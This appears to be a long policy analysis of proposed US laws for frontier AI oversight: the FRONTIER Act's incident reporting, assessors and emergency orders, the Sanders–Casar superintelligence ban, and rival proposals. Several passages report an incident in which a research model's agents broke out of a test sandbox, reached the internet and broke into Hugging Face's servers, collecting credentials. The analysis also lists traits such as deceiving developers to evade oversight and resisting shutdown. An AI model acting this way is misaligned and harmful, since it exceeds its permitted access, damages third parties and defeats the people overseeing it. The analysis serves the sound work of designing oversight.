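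Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

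Only the deception trigger has an exception for testing, so a company in OpenAI's position could not avoid reporting a loss of control just because it happened during an evaluation. The bill also covers models used only internally. It would therefore cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, provided it passed the compute threshold.

However, the bill never defines "loss of control." If the term covers agents reaching the internet against the rules, OpenAI's 72 hours to report would have started in late May, when one of its teams saw this happen. That was about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the term means that a developer has tried to stop a system and failed, OpenAI might have had nothing to report before the break-in, and perhaps nothing after it.

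Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted to strengthen it after the incident. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he was seeking a committee vote in September and new language on model containment.

### What a licensed assessor would do

Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body that Commerce licenses. Unlike the yearly auditor, it would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first.

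After each report, the company has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will respond to any recommendations. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the company must send the opinion to Commerce. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the assessor has seven days to file a supplemental report. If the assessor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

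But the text never clearly requires the company to make the recommended fixes. The company must describe what it has done or intends to do, and it can be fined for misrepresenting this, but openly refusing a recommendation does not appear to be a violation. Commerce must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," which might help, though that line appears among the rules for licensing assessors and may apply only to them. Otherwise the government can order another assessment or publicize the problem, and its next step is an emergency order, which leaves too few options between a critical report and a shutdown.

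The standard assessors must apply is also hard to use. A company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to society and has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. Many people would not accept that risk for that benefit. An assessor who put the chance at 12% would also fail the same model, and nobody can currently estimate such probabilities precisely enough to make the test reliable.

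### How the emergency order works

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary could halt a training run, cut off one group of users, or allow a model to run only with certain safeguards. An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so that the developer could not bring the model back under another name.

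To issue a final order, the Secretary must find in writing that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk and give the facts behind that finding. The Secretary could act before anyone is hurt, for example on an assessor's finding that a model could help build a biological weapon. Such a finding would not be enough under the AI Kill Switch Act.

The bill is less clear about how urgent the danger must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this could cover any model that carries a material risk today, even if the harm might be years away. A court would probably expect more urgency, but the definition gives little basis for requiring it.

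The size of the threatened harm is a more serious obstacle. At Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets. Commerce would have had to show that the agents' behavior created a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It could have pointed to the credentials they collected, but that argument would have been open to dispute, and officials would have had to make it during the attack.

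In an emergency, the Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides that there is no time. The order could then run as follows:

- **Day 0.** The order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer.
- **Day 10.** This is the developer's last day to request an expedited hearing.
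- **Day 40.** If the developer waited until day 10, the Secretary must decide by now. Commerce must show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.
- **Day 45.** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
- **Day 135.** A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it for up to another 90 days.

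A developer could therefore be shut down for 45 days before it could ask a court to review the order, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could never get ordinary review. This would let officials impose a six-week shutdown on weak evidence, although they could not repeat it on the same facts.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a judge who disagrees with a reasonable order would usually still have to uphold it.

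The procedure for lifting an order is a major improvement on the AI Kill Switch Act, which has none. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets them. A developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days of its issue.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in Lieu's bill. But anyone who willfully violates one could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

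The bill does not require developers to maintain a working off switch, so Commerce could order a company to suspend a model and then find that the company had never prepared to do so. Lieu's bill would add that requirement, but the two bills could conflict. Section 8 of the Commerce bill would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could not authorize such restrictions unless they expressly referred to Section 8. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, a developer could argue that Section 8 blocks some orders from Homeland Security.

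### The revision and the competing drafts

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that addresses several of these problems. The bill would create an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary. The office could issue corrective orders, which would presumably let it require a fix without declaring an emergency. Developers would also have to report near misses, events that could have become serious incidents. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May seems a good example of what developers should report.

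The summary leaves many details open, and Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the bill text had still not been released. The revision is Trahan's, and it is unclear whether Obernolte accepts it. His support matters because the original bill's main political strength was that a senior Republican had written it.

On the same day, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name.) *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy also mentions outside checks on companies' work. Beyer said the sponsors were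 still taking advice on the text, so the outline is better evidence of growing agreement on the basic design than of how Congress will settle the difficult details.

Senators from both parties have been working on their own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce it as early as the following week. The negotiators' draft includes a power to block releases and a duty of care, which is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty would help with dangers that no specific rule anticipates, but it would leave companies less certain about what they must do. The power to block releases would go further than Section 8 if it could be used without an imminent catastrophe.

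The American AI Security Act, proposed by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the government do more of the testing itself. Commerce would write the rules, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would take up to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer following the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

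Anthropic was more cautious about government power in a draft bill that it circulated privately and Politico published in October. Under the draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. This would avoid the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review, but the government would lose time at the start of an emergency. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

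Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved closer to the stronger proposals. On November 30 he outlined legislation that would let the government block models found unsafe in testing and would place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also reported criticism from people who want a ban on superintelligent AI and think slowing down is not enough.

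### Whether federal law should replace state law

The hardest political dispute is over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. Obernolte and Trahan began in June with a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies develop AI models. States could still have regulated how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

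The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

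The word "new" makes it unclear what happens to laws that states have already passed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027 and Illinois' audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

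As its sponsors read it, the bill would remove some safeguards before replacing them. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so California's reporting duty would presumably end as soon as the president signed the bill. Commerce would then have 180 days to set up its own reporting system, and companies would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. Congress could easily fix this by keeping state rules in force until the federal ones begin.

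The clause on incident reporting covers incidents involving any AI model, but the federal duty to report applies only to frontier models. A smaller developer below the compute threshold would not have to report incidents to Commerce, and a state might be unable to require a report either.

Supporters of preemption have a reasonable concern. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, warns against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws." A company might have to prepare several audits of the same safeguards and report one incident under many definitions when its engineers should be dealing with the incident. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model also would not stay inside one state.

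Opponents answer that states have acted when Congress has not. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports versions of this argument against the June draft from Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Congress' record makes it a good argument. A permanent ban on state rules would also be risky because AI changes fast and Congress might take years to correct a mistake.

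Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 2025 executive order directed Commerce to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with AI laws that it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts by June. Withholding money may discourage states from passing new laws, but it does not cancel existing ones. Lieu's office responded to the order by saying that only Congress can create a national framework that preempts state law.

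Trahan's revision would turn the federal rules into a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want a floor, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Democrats are about to control the House, so a bill that sets a ceiling looks unlikely to pass there.

However, preemption is much of what developers and many Republicans hoped to get from a federal law, and a bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate. States are also likely to become more active. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of government in six more states. This makes a federal floor more valuable to its supporters and more worrying to companies. A compromise could let states keep stricter standards but require them to accept a single federal incident report.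 The FRONTIER Act already provides part of that system by letting state attorneys general sue over violations and sign up to receive the reports that Commerce gets.

### Whether Commerce could do the job

The introduced bill creates its main regulator, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, in one line of the definitions. The Secretary would appoint this official, who would have to write the rules for safety frameworks, license assessors, review incident reports and decide disputes over what companies can redact. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days, far less time than CISA spent on its incident-reporting rule.

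The FRONTIER Act authorizes no money for the office and gives the under secretary no special power to hire technical experts at higher pay. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The June draft was more realistic because it would have given CAISI, Commerce's existing testing center, a firm legal basis and authorized $100 million a year for three years. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI.

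The center would be a weak base in any case. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

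The office would need technical expertise even if, as supporters can argue, private assessors did most of the technical work. Before licensing an assessor, the under secretary must find that every part of its plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. That requires judging the assessor's method for evaluating frontier models, and an office that cannot evaluate those models itself would struggle to do so.

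A slow office would also delay the whole system. Very large developers don't have to retain an assessor until a year after Commerce licenses the first assessor able to take a client, so the duty would never begin if Commerce licensed no one. Even if Commerce met its 180-day deadline and issued a license the same day, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment, and the first report could take another six months.

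Political pressure is another problem. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some thought this could bring the center more attention and money, but critics feared it could change or mute the center's findings. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision on emergency orders to the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet whose department also promotes American business. The Secretary must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice. Trahan's proposed office might be better organized, but its assistant secretary would still work for the Secretary.

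### Whether paid assessors can be independent

Each very large developer would choose its own assessor and presumably pay it. An assessor that finds serious problems may lose the contract, while one known for leniency may attract clients. The pressure to be lenient would be greater because probably no more than about ten companies would qualify as very large, so losing one client could put an assessor out of business.

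The bill has some good safeguards against this. Commerce must confirm that an assessor is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. A lead assessor must personally certify each report. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would study the market every year and look for threats to independence.

The strongest safeguard is that Commerce must revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor verified fail to meet the required standard. The assessor can keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a direct reason to report problems in writing. But the safeguard works only if Commerce can tell when a model has fallen short, so a weak office would also make assessors less effective.

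For the yearly audit, the bill bans financial interests between the auditor and the company, as well as payments that depend on the result. It doesn't repeat those bans for licensed assessors, whose judgments matter more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to Commerce's rules. The bill also doesn't stop a company from replacing an assessor after a critical report.

Assessors would also be largely immune from lawsuits. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not recover anything from a careless assessor. Without some immunity, most organizations might refuse the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But this much immunity removes an important reason for assessors to be careful.

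Gottheimer raises a different objection, that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is convincing for some risks. An assessor without access to classified information may not know which steps in building a biological weapon are hardest, so it could overlook a model's help with those steps. The FRONTIER Act lets assessors subcontract to specialists but gives them no way to obtain clearances. Government testers could handle risks that require classified information to assess, while private assessors examined the company's safeguards and internal controls.

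Even imperfect assessors would improve on what happened after the Hugging Face incident. Unlike METR's team, a licensed assessor would have continuing access, and Commerce would receive its full report. Congress could make the assessor much harder to pressure by having Commerce assign it to a company for a fixed term and pay it from a fee on all very large developers.

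## The case for a separate AI agency or department

Lori Trahan's proposed office would still report to the Secretary of Commerce. Other members of Congress want a regulator outside the existing departments, whose permission companies would need before building or releasing an advanced model. The most developed plan is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced in September 2026. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt advanced AI development until the department was ready to supervise it.

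### Earlier proposals

The proposal for a separate AI agency predates the incidents of 2026. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license work on models above a certain level of capability. The agency would enforce safety standards and could revoke the license of a company that failed to meet them. Congress did not act on his suggestion.

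The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a framework that September. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, with the power to audit them. The framework was only an outline, and no licensing law followed.

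A more detailed plan came in December 2024 with U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led in the Senate. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, headed by a Senate-confirmed official. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to run the office's tests and submit the results, which the office could have taken up to 90 days to review. The office could have banned the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years.

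A developer could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Each step could have taken another 90 days, so a dispute might have kept a model off the market for about nine months. But the bill did not expressly require a developer to wait for the first review to finish before releasing its model. It also covered only models that left the developer's custody, so the office would have had no authority over the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Romney's group introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

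Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower plan in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Energy Department, which runs the nation's nuclear weapons laboratories, test advanced models. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost them at least $1 million a day.

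The bill makes release depend only on taking part in the program, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the results were very poor. The program would mostly gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

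Between 2023 and 2025, the proposals became more precise, but the proposed regulator became weaker, going from an independent licensing body to a Commerce office that could block releases, and then to a testing program without that power. This trend had started to reverse even before the Hugging Face incident. On June 15, 2026, a House member introduced the bill tracked on AIP's page *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which lists no cosponsors.

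### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Sanders introduced S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original House sponsors, has urged her party to make a pause and a ban its top priority on the first day of the new Congress.

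The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that only matched people at many things might have met that test, and a developer could have argued for years about what "a broad range" meant. Requiring a system to surpass people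 in most domains sets a higher bar, though someone still has to choose the domains and the people to compare it with.

The second definition is harder to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. The department would probably rely on what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; deceiving humans; and modifying the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring list others, including breaking into secured systems without authorization and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. The law firm treats these as part of the definition of superintelligence, but they fit better as precursors because a system could do all of them and still be worse than people at most tasks.

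These characteristics could matter more than the headline ban. OpenAI's research model broke into another company's production servers, so it would probably have had at least one of them. The department would not need to show that the model had caused deaths or economic damage. But the list may cover too much, because many models can deceive a person if instructed to play a game that requires it. A sensible rule would have to distinguish those models from one that deceives its own developer to avoid oversight.

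### Permission to build and power to stop

The bill would require a permit to build advanced systems that are not superintelligent, which developers can now build without one. The requirement would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the new secretary would adjust that threshold each year. It is one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so ten thousand chips that would need 116 days to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold would reach this one in less than 12.

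Stan reports that a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell an advanced system. The company would have to submit a plan before development began and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. A board of AI experts would advise the department on the rules.

At the first approval, officials could check how the company would protect the weights, contain the model during tests and decide when to stop. They could not learn much about the model's abilities from a plan, because a developer often does not know what a model can do until it has trained it. The final review could then concentrate on what the finished model could do. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to run ExploitGym, and an official who had to approve such a test might have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed.

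The department could also order a dangerous system that was already running to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Cutting off an agent's internet access could stop it from reaching new targets while investigators examined it.

The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Training a model to refuse a request usually leaves the underlying ability in place, so officials would need a good way to check that a developer had removed the ability itself. Destroying the system would be more certain, at least for copies the government could find. Lieu's bill would instead make developers preserve the weights after a shutdown. Destruction seems the better choice for a system that could overpower humanity, but officials would need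 to be very sure because they could not undo it.

People who recklessly violated certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for 10 years. The FRONTIER Act requires a willful violation for a prison sentence. Recklessness is easier to prove, because a prosecutor need only show that someone consciously ignored a serious risk. This lower standard would worry researchers if the definition of superintelligence stayed vague.

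Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide describes companies losing their authorization to operate and forfeiting assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. Either outcome would deter a rich developer better than a daily fine. But dissolving a company would not delete its models, so the government would need to secure the weights before the staff left.

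### How long the pause could last

The pause would start when the bill became law and end when the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. People could presumably keep using models already on the market.

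"Fully staffed" is a strange condition for ending a pause, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. Neither the sponsors' summary nor The Standard's account gives a staffing target or a deadline for ending the pause. The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests a plausible range of one to three years. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013.

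Suppose the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and the department finished its rules while it was hiring. Suppose also that each approval took 90 days, as in the 2024 bill, and that training a new model took 116 days. The earliest dates would then be:

| Time to staff the department | Pause ends | Release of a model trained before the pause | Release of a model planned after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
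| One year | July 2028 | September 2028 | April 2029 |
| Three years | July 2030 | September 2030 | April 2031 |

A one-year staffing period would therefore mean about 22 months without a newly trained advanced model, and a three-year period almost four years. If officials finished hiring before they began writing rules, and then took a year to write them, every date would be a year later. Casar says that AI went from the first version of ChatGPT to models that nobody can properly control in just four years. A three-year pause would last three-quarters as long as that period.

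For someone who thinks the next generation of models could kill millions of people, this is a reason to support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If he is right, four years without a new model would be a small loss by comparison, but if the danger is much smaller, the pause would delay medical and scientific benefits for little gain.

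The condition would also give the president control over the length of the pause. A president who wanted AI to advance quickly could shorten it by hiring fast, declaring the department fully staffed and approving weak rules, while one who opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," so he would have a strong reason to end the pause early. With a three-year start, the decision would pass to his successor, who takes office in January 2029.

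A long pause could also make existing models less safe. Developers often fix dangerous behavior by fine-tuning the model, and the reported ban on modifying and fine-tuning has no obvious exception for repairs. Developers could still add filters around the model or withdraw it, but some flaws can only be fixed by changing the weights. Researchers who retrain advanced models to study how they fail would also have to stop. Congress should allow both the repairs and the research under supervision.

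The pause might not prevent another Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had already trained its research model and was running it in an internal test. If "deploy" means releasing a system to outsiders, as in the 2024 bill, the pause would let a company keep running such tests on models it had trained earlier. The rules on precursor characteristics might stop these tests, but only if someone enforced those rules before the department opened.

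Foreign competition is another concern. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But the pause would begin immediately, and negotiations could take years. Export controls might slow foreign developers that depend on American chips, but a three-year pause would give them much more time to catch up than a one-year pause.

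### What El-Sayed and Khanna propose

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency instead of a cabinet department. His framework, AI Under Control, builds on the Sanders–Casar plan, according to Crowell & Moring. El-Sayed's framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones, and would require companies to report breaches. He takes office in January, so the framework is not yet a bill.

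An independent agency usually has several members with fixed terms, while a cabinet secretary serves only as long as the president wants. El-Sayed's model could therefore make the regulator more independent of the White House, if the courts let Congress protect the agency's leaders from removal. The agency would probably respond more slowly in an emergency, because several members would have to agree unless the law let the chair act alone.

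Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain federal safeguards are in place. AI company employees could face criminal penalties for deploying unauthorized systems or disabling safeguards. The bill would treat the deployment of models that destroy civilian populations as a crime against humanity. Crowell & Moring mentions no new agency in Khanna's plan, but someone would have to decide which models can improve themselves and when the safeguards are adequate.

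That decision would be difficult because the boundary is not obvious. A model that suggests a better way to clean training data helps build its successor, and so does one that runs the whole research project. A ban on both would stop ordinary engineering, while a ban on only full automation might apply too late.

### Why supporters want a separate body

One argument for a separate agency is that people who understand how frontier models behave are hard to hire. Pending bills would divide AI safety work among the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy and the National Security Agency, and each would need such people. A single agency might find enough of them to form a working team.

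A separate department would also make responsibility clearer. Even the 2024 bill, which set up a single office, required it to coordinate with eight other agencies. When Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, it did not know whose agents were responsible. A department that had licensed every company training advanced systems could have contacted all of them that day and required answers. This would have helped only if OpenAI could have recognized its own agents, but a question from its regulator would have given it a good reason to check its records sooner.

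Unlike the Commerce Department, a separate regulator would also not have to promote the industry it supervised. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974, partly because one agency had been doing both. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and FedScoop reports that Congress has not formally authorized the center. A law could give an office in Commerce a permanent name and mission, but its head would still answer to a secretary who wants American companies to sell more AI.

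The biggest difference between this plan and the others is prior approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model keeps running until Commerce can show an imminent catastrophic risk. Under a permit system, the developer has to satisfy the regulator before release, so the model stays off the market while doubts remain. Which system is better depends mainly on whether one is more worried about wrongly approving a model or wrongly delaying one. Wrongly approving a model might cause irreparable damage, while a wrongful delay causes losses that later approval can at least limit.

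Sanders and Casar also argue that companies have had their chance to slow down voluntarily. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites past statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would halt or delay work if their safeguards could not keep up, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor those statements. A company that stops alone may lose customers to one that does not, so even sincere executives have a reason to continue. A permit system would at least bind every American developer at once.

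Still, prior approval does not require a separate body. The 2024 bill gave a Commerce office the power to block releases and let it hire up to 50 people outside normal civil-service pay rules. The argument about promotion does support separation, but it supports El-Sayed's independent agency more strongly than a cabinet department. A Secretary of AI would be outside the Commerce Department but would still work for a president who regards superintelligence as a race to win.

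### Objections and replies

Start-up time is the most immediate problem. A new department needs a secretary, lawyers, technical staff and secure computers before it can approve anything. Developers would keep releasing models while it got organized unless there were a pause, which would stop the industry if the department were slow.

Supporters can reply that Congress could move the Commerce Department's testers into the new body on the first day and borrow specialists from other agencies, as the 2024 bill proposed. These staff could then review the riskiest models under temporary rules. This would reduce the delay, but the Commerce center's budget pays for only about 40 people, too few to review every system above 10^25 operations. Congress would do better to start with a higher threshold and lower it as the staff grew.

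Critics also object to the cost and doubt that the government would spend the money well. *Bern notice*, a Blaze Media opinion piece, cites a $9 billion loss at the Postal Service and a $598.4 million adjusted operating loss at Amtrak in fiscal year 2025. It concedes that these comparisons do not prove a regulator would fail. They are weak evidence, because delivering mail and running trains are very different from reviewing AI models.

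An AI regulator would cost little compared with what the industry spends. The 2024 bill authorized $50 million, which would pay 200 people $250,000 each for a year and leave nothing for computing. A cabinet department would cost more because it would also need inspectors, lawyers and its own computers. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If ten companies each spent that much, a 1% levy on their spending would raise about $333 million a year, though the shortage of qualified people would be harder to solve than the lack of money.

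However, a regulator that depended on ten companies for fees and recruits would be easier for the industry to capture. Staff who hoped for jobs at those companies might avoid angering them. Large developers could also use a permit system to keep out competitors, since they can afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than new companies can. Altman's early support for licensing raises the suspicion that he had this in mind, although he may also have believed what he said about the risks.

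Supporters can fairly reply that the FRONTIER Act's private assessors are also open to capture. A public agency could ban its staff for several years from joining a company they had regulated, publish its reasons for each decision, and collect a levy that did not depend on approvals. Small developers would need a cheaper and faster review. These protections would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it, because most people qualified to judge frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or might want to.

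Blaze Media's stronger objection is that officials who decide which systems may proceed could favor companies that support the president and delay those that do not. A permit system increases this danger because the government can hurt a company through delay alone, without accusing it of anything. Written standards, firm deadlines and a quick route to court would help, but the law also needs to specify what happens when the government misses a deadline. If the system is approved automatically, as in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, understaffing weakens safety. If it stays blocked, an official can punish a developer by doing nothing. Sending missed deadlines to a judge would avoid both outcomes, but the judge would have to decide technical questions.

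Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the plan goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach." Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard, so he would probably veto a bill built around it.

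The remaining objection is that a new department would overlap with existing regulators, which already oversee many uses of AI, such as software in medical devices. A company could end up needing two approvals for one product. To avoid this, the new department could regulate how companies build and secure general-purpose models, while existing agencies regulate what people use them for. That division works well except when the department wants to disconnect a model that hospitals depend on. For such cases, the law would need to specify who warns the hospitals and whether the health regulator can ask for a delay.

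Overlap with the other AI bills would be more awkward. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could block a Department of AI's emergency orders just as it could block Homeland Security's, unless the law creating the department expressly referred to it.

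## The case for relying on standards, liability and voluntary commitments

Opponents of a federal shutdown power and a new regulator disagree on what to do instead. The Trump administration relies on voluntary cooperation, largely because it fears losing a technological race with China. Some security specialists want binding rules but think a mandatory kill switch would create a new weakness or be used too late. Several members of Congress have proposed setting standards for organizations that run AI agents, or allowing lawsuits against companies whose agents break into other people's systems.

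### The administration's voluntary approach

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a system that works roughly like this:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models."
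- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

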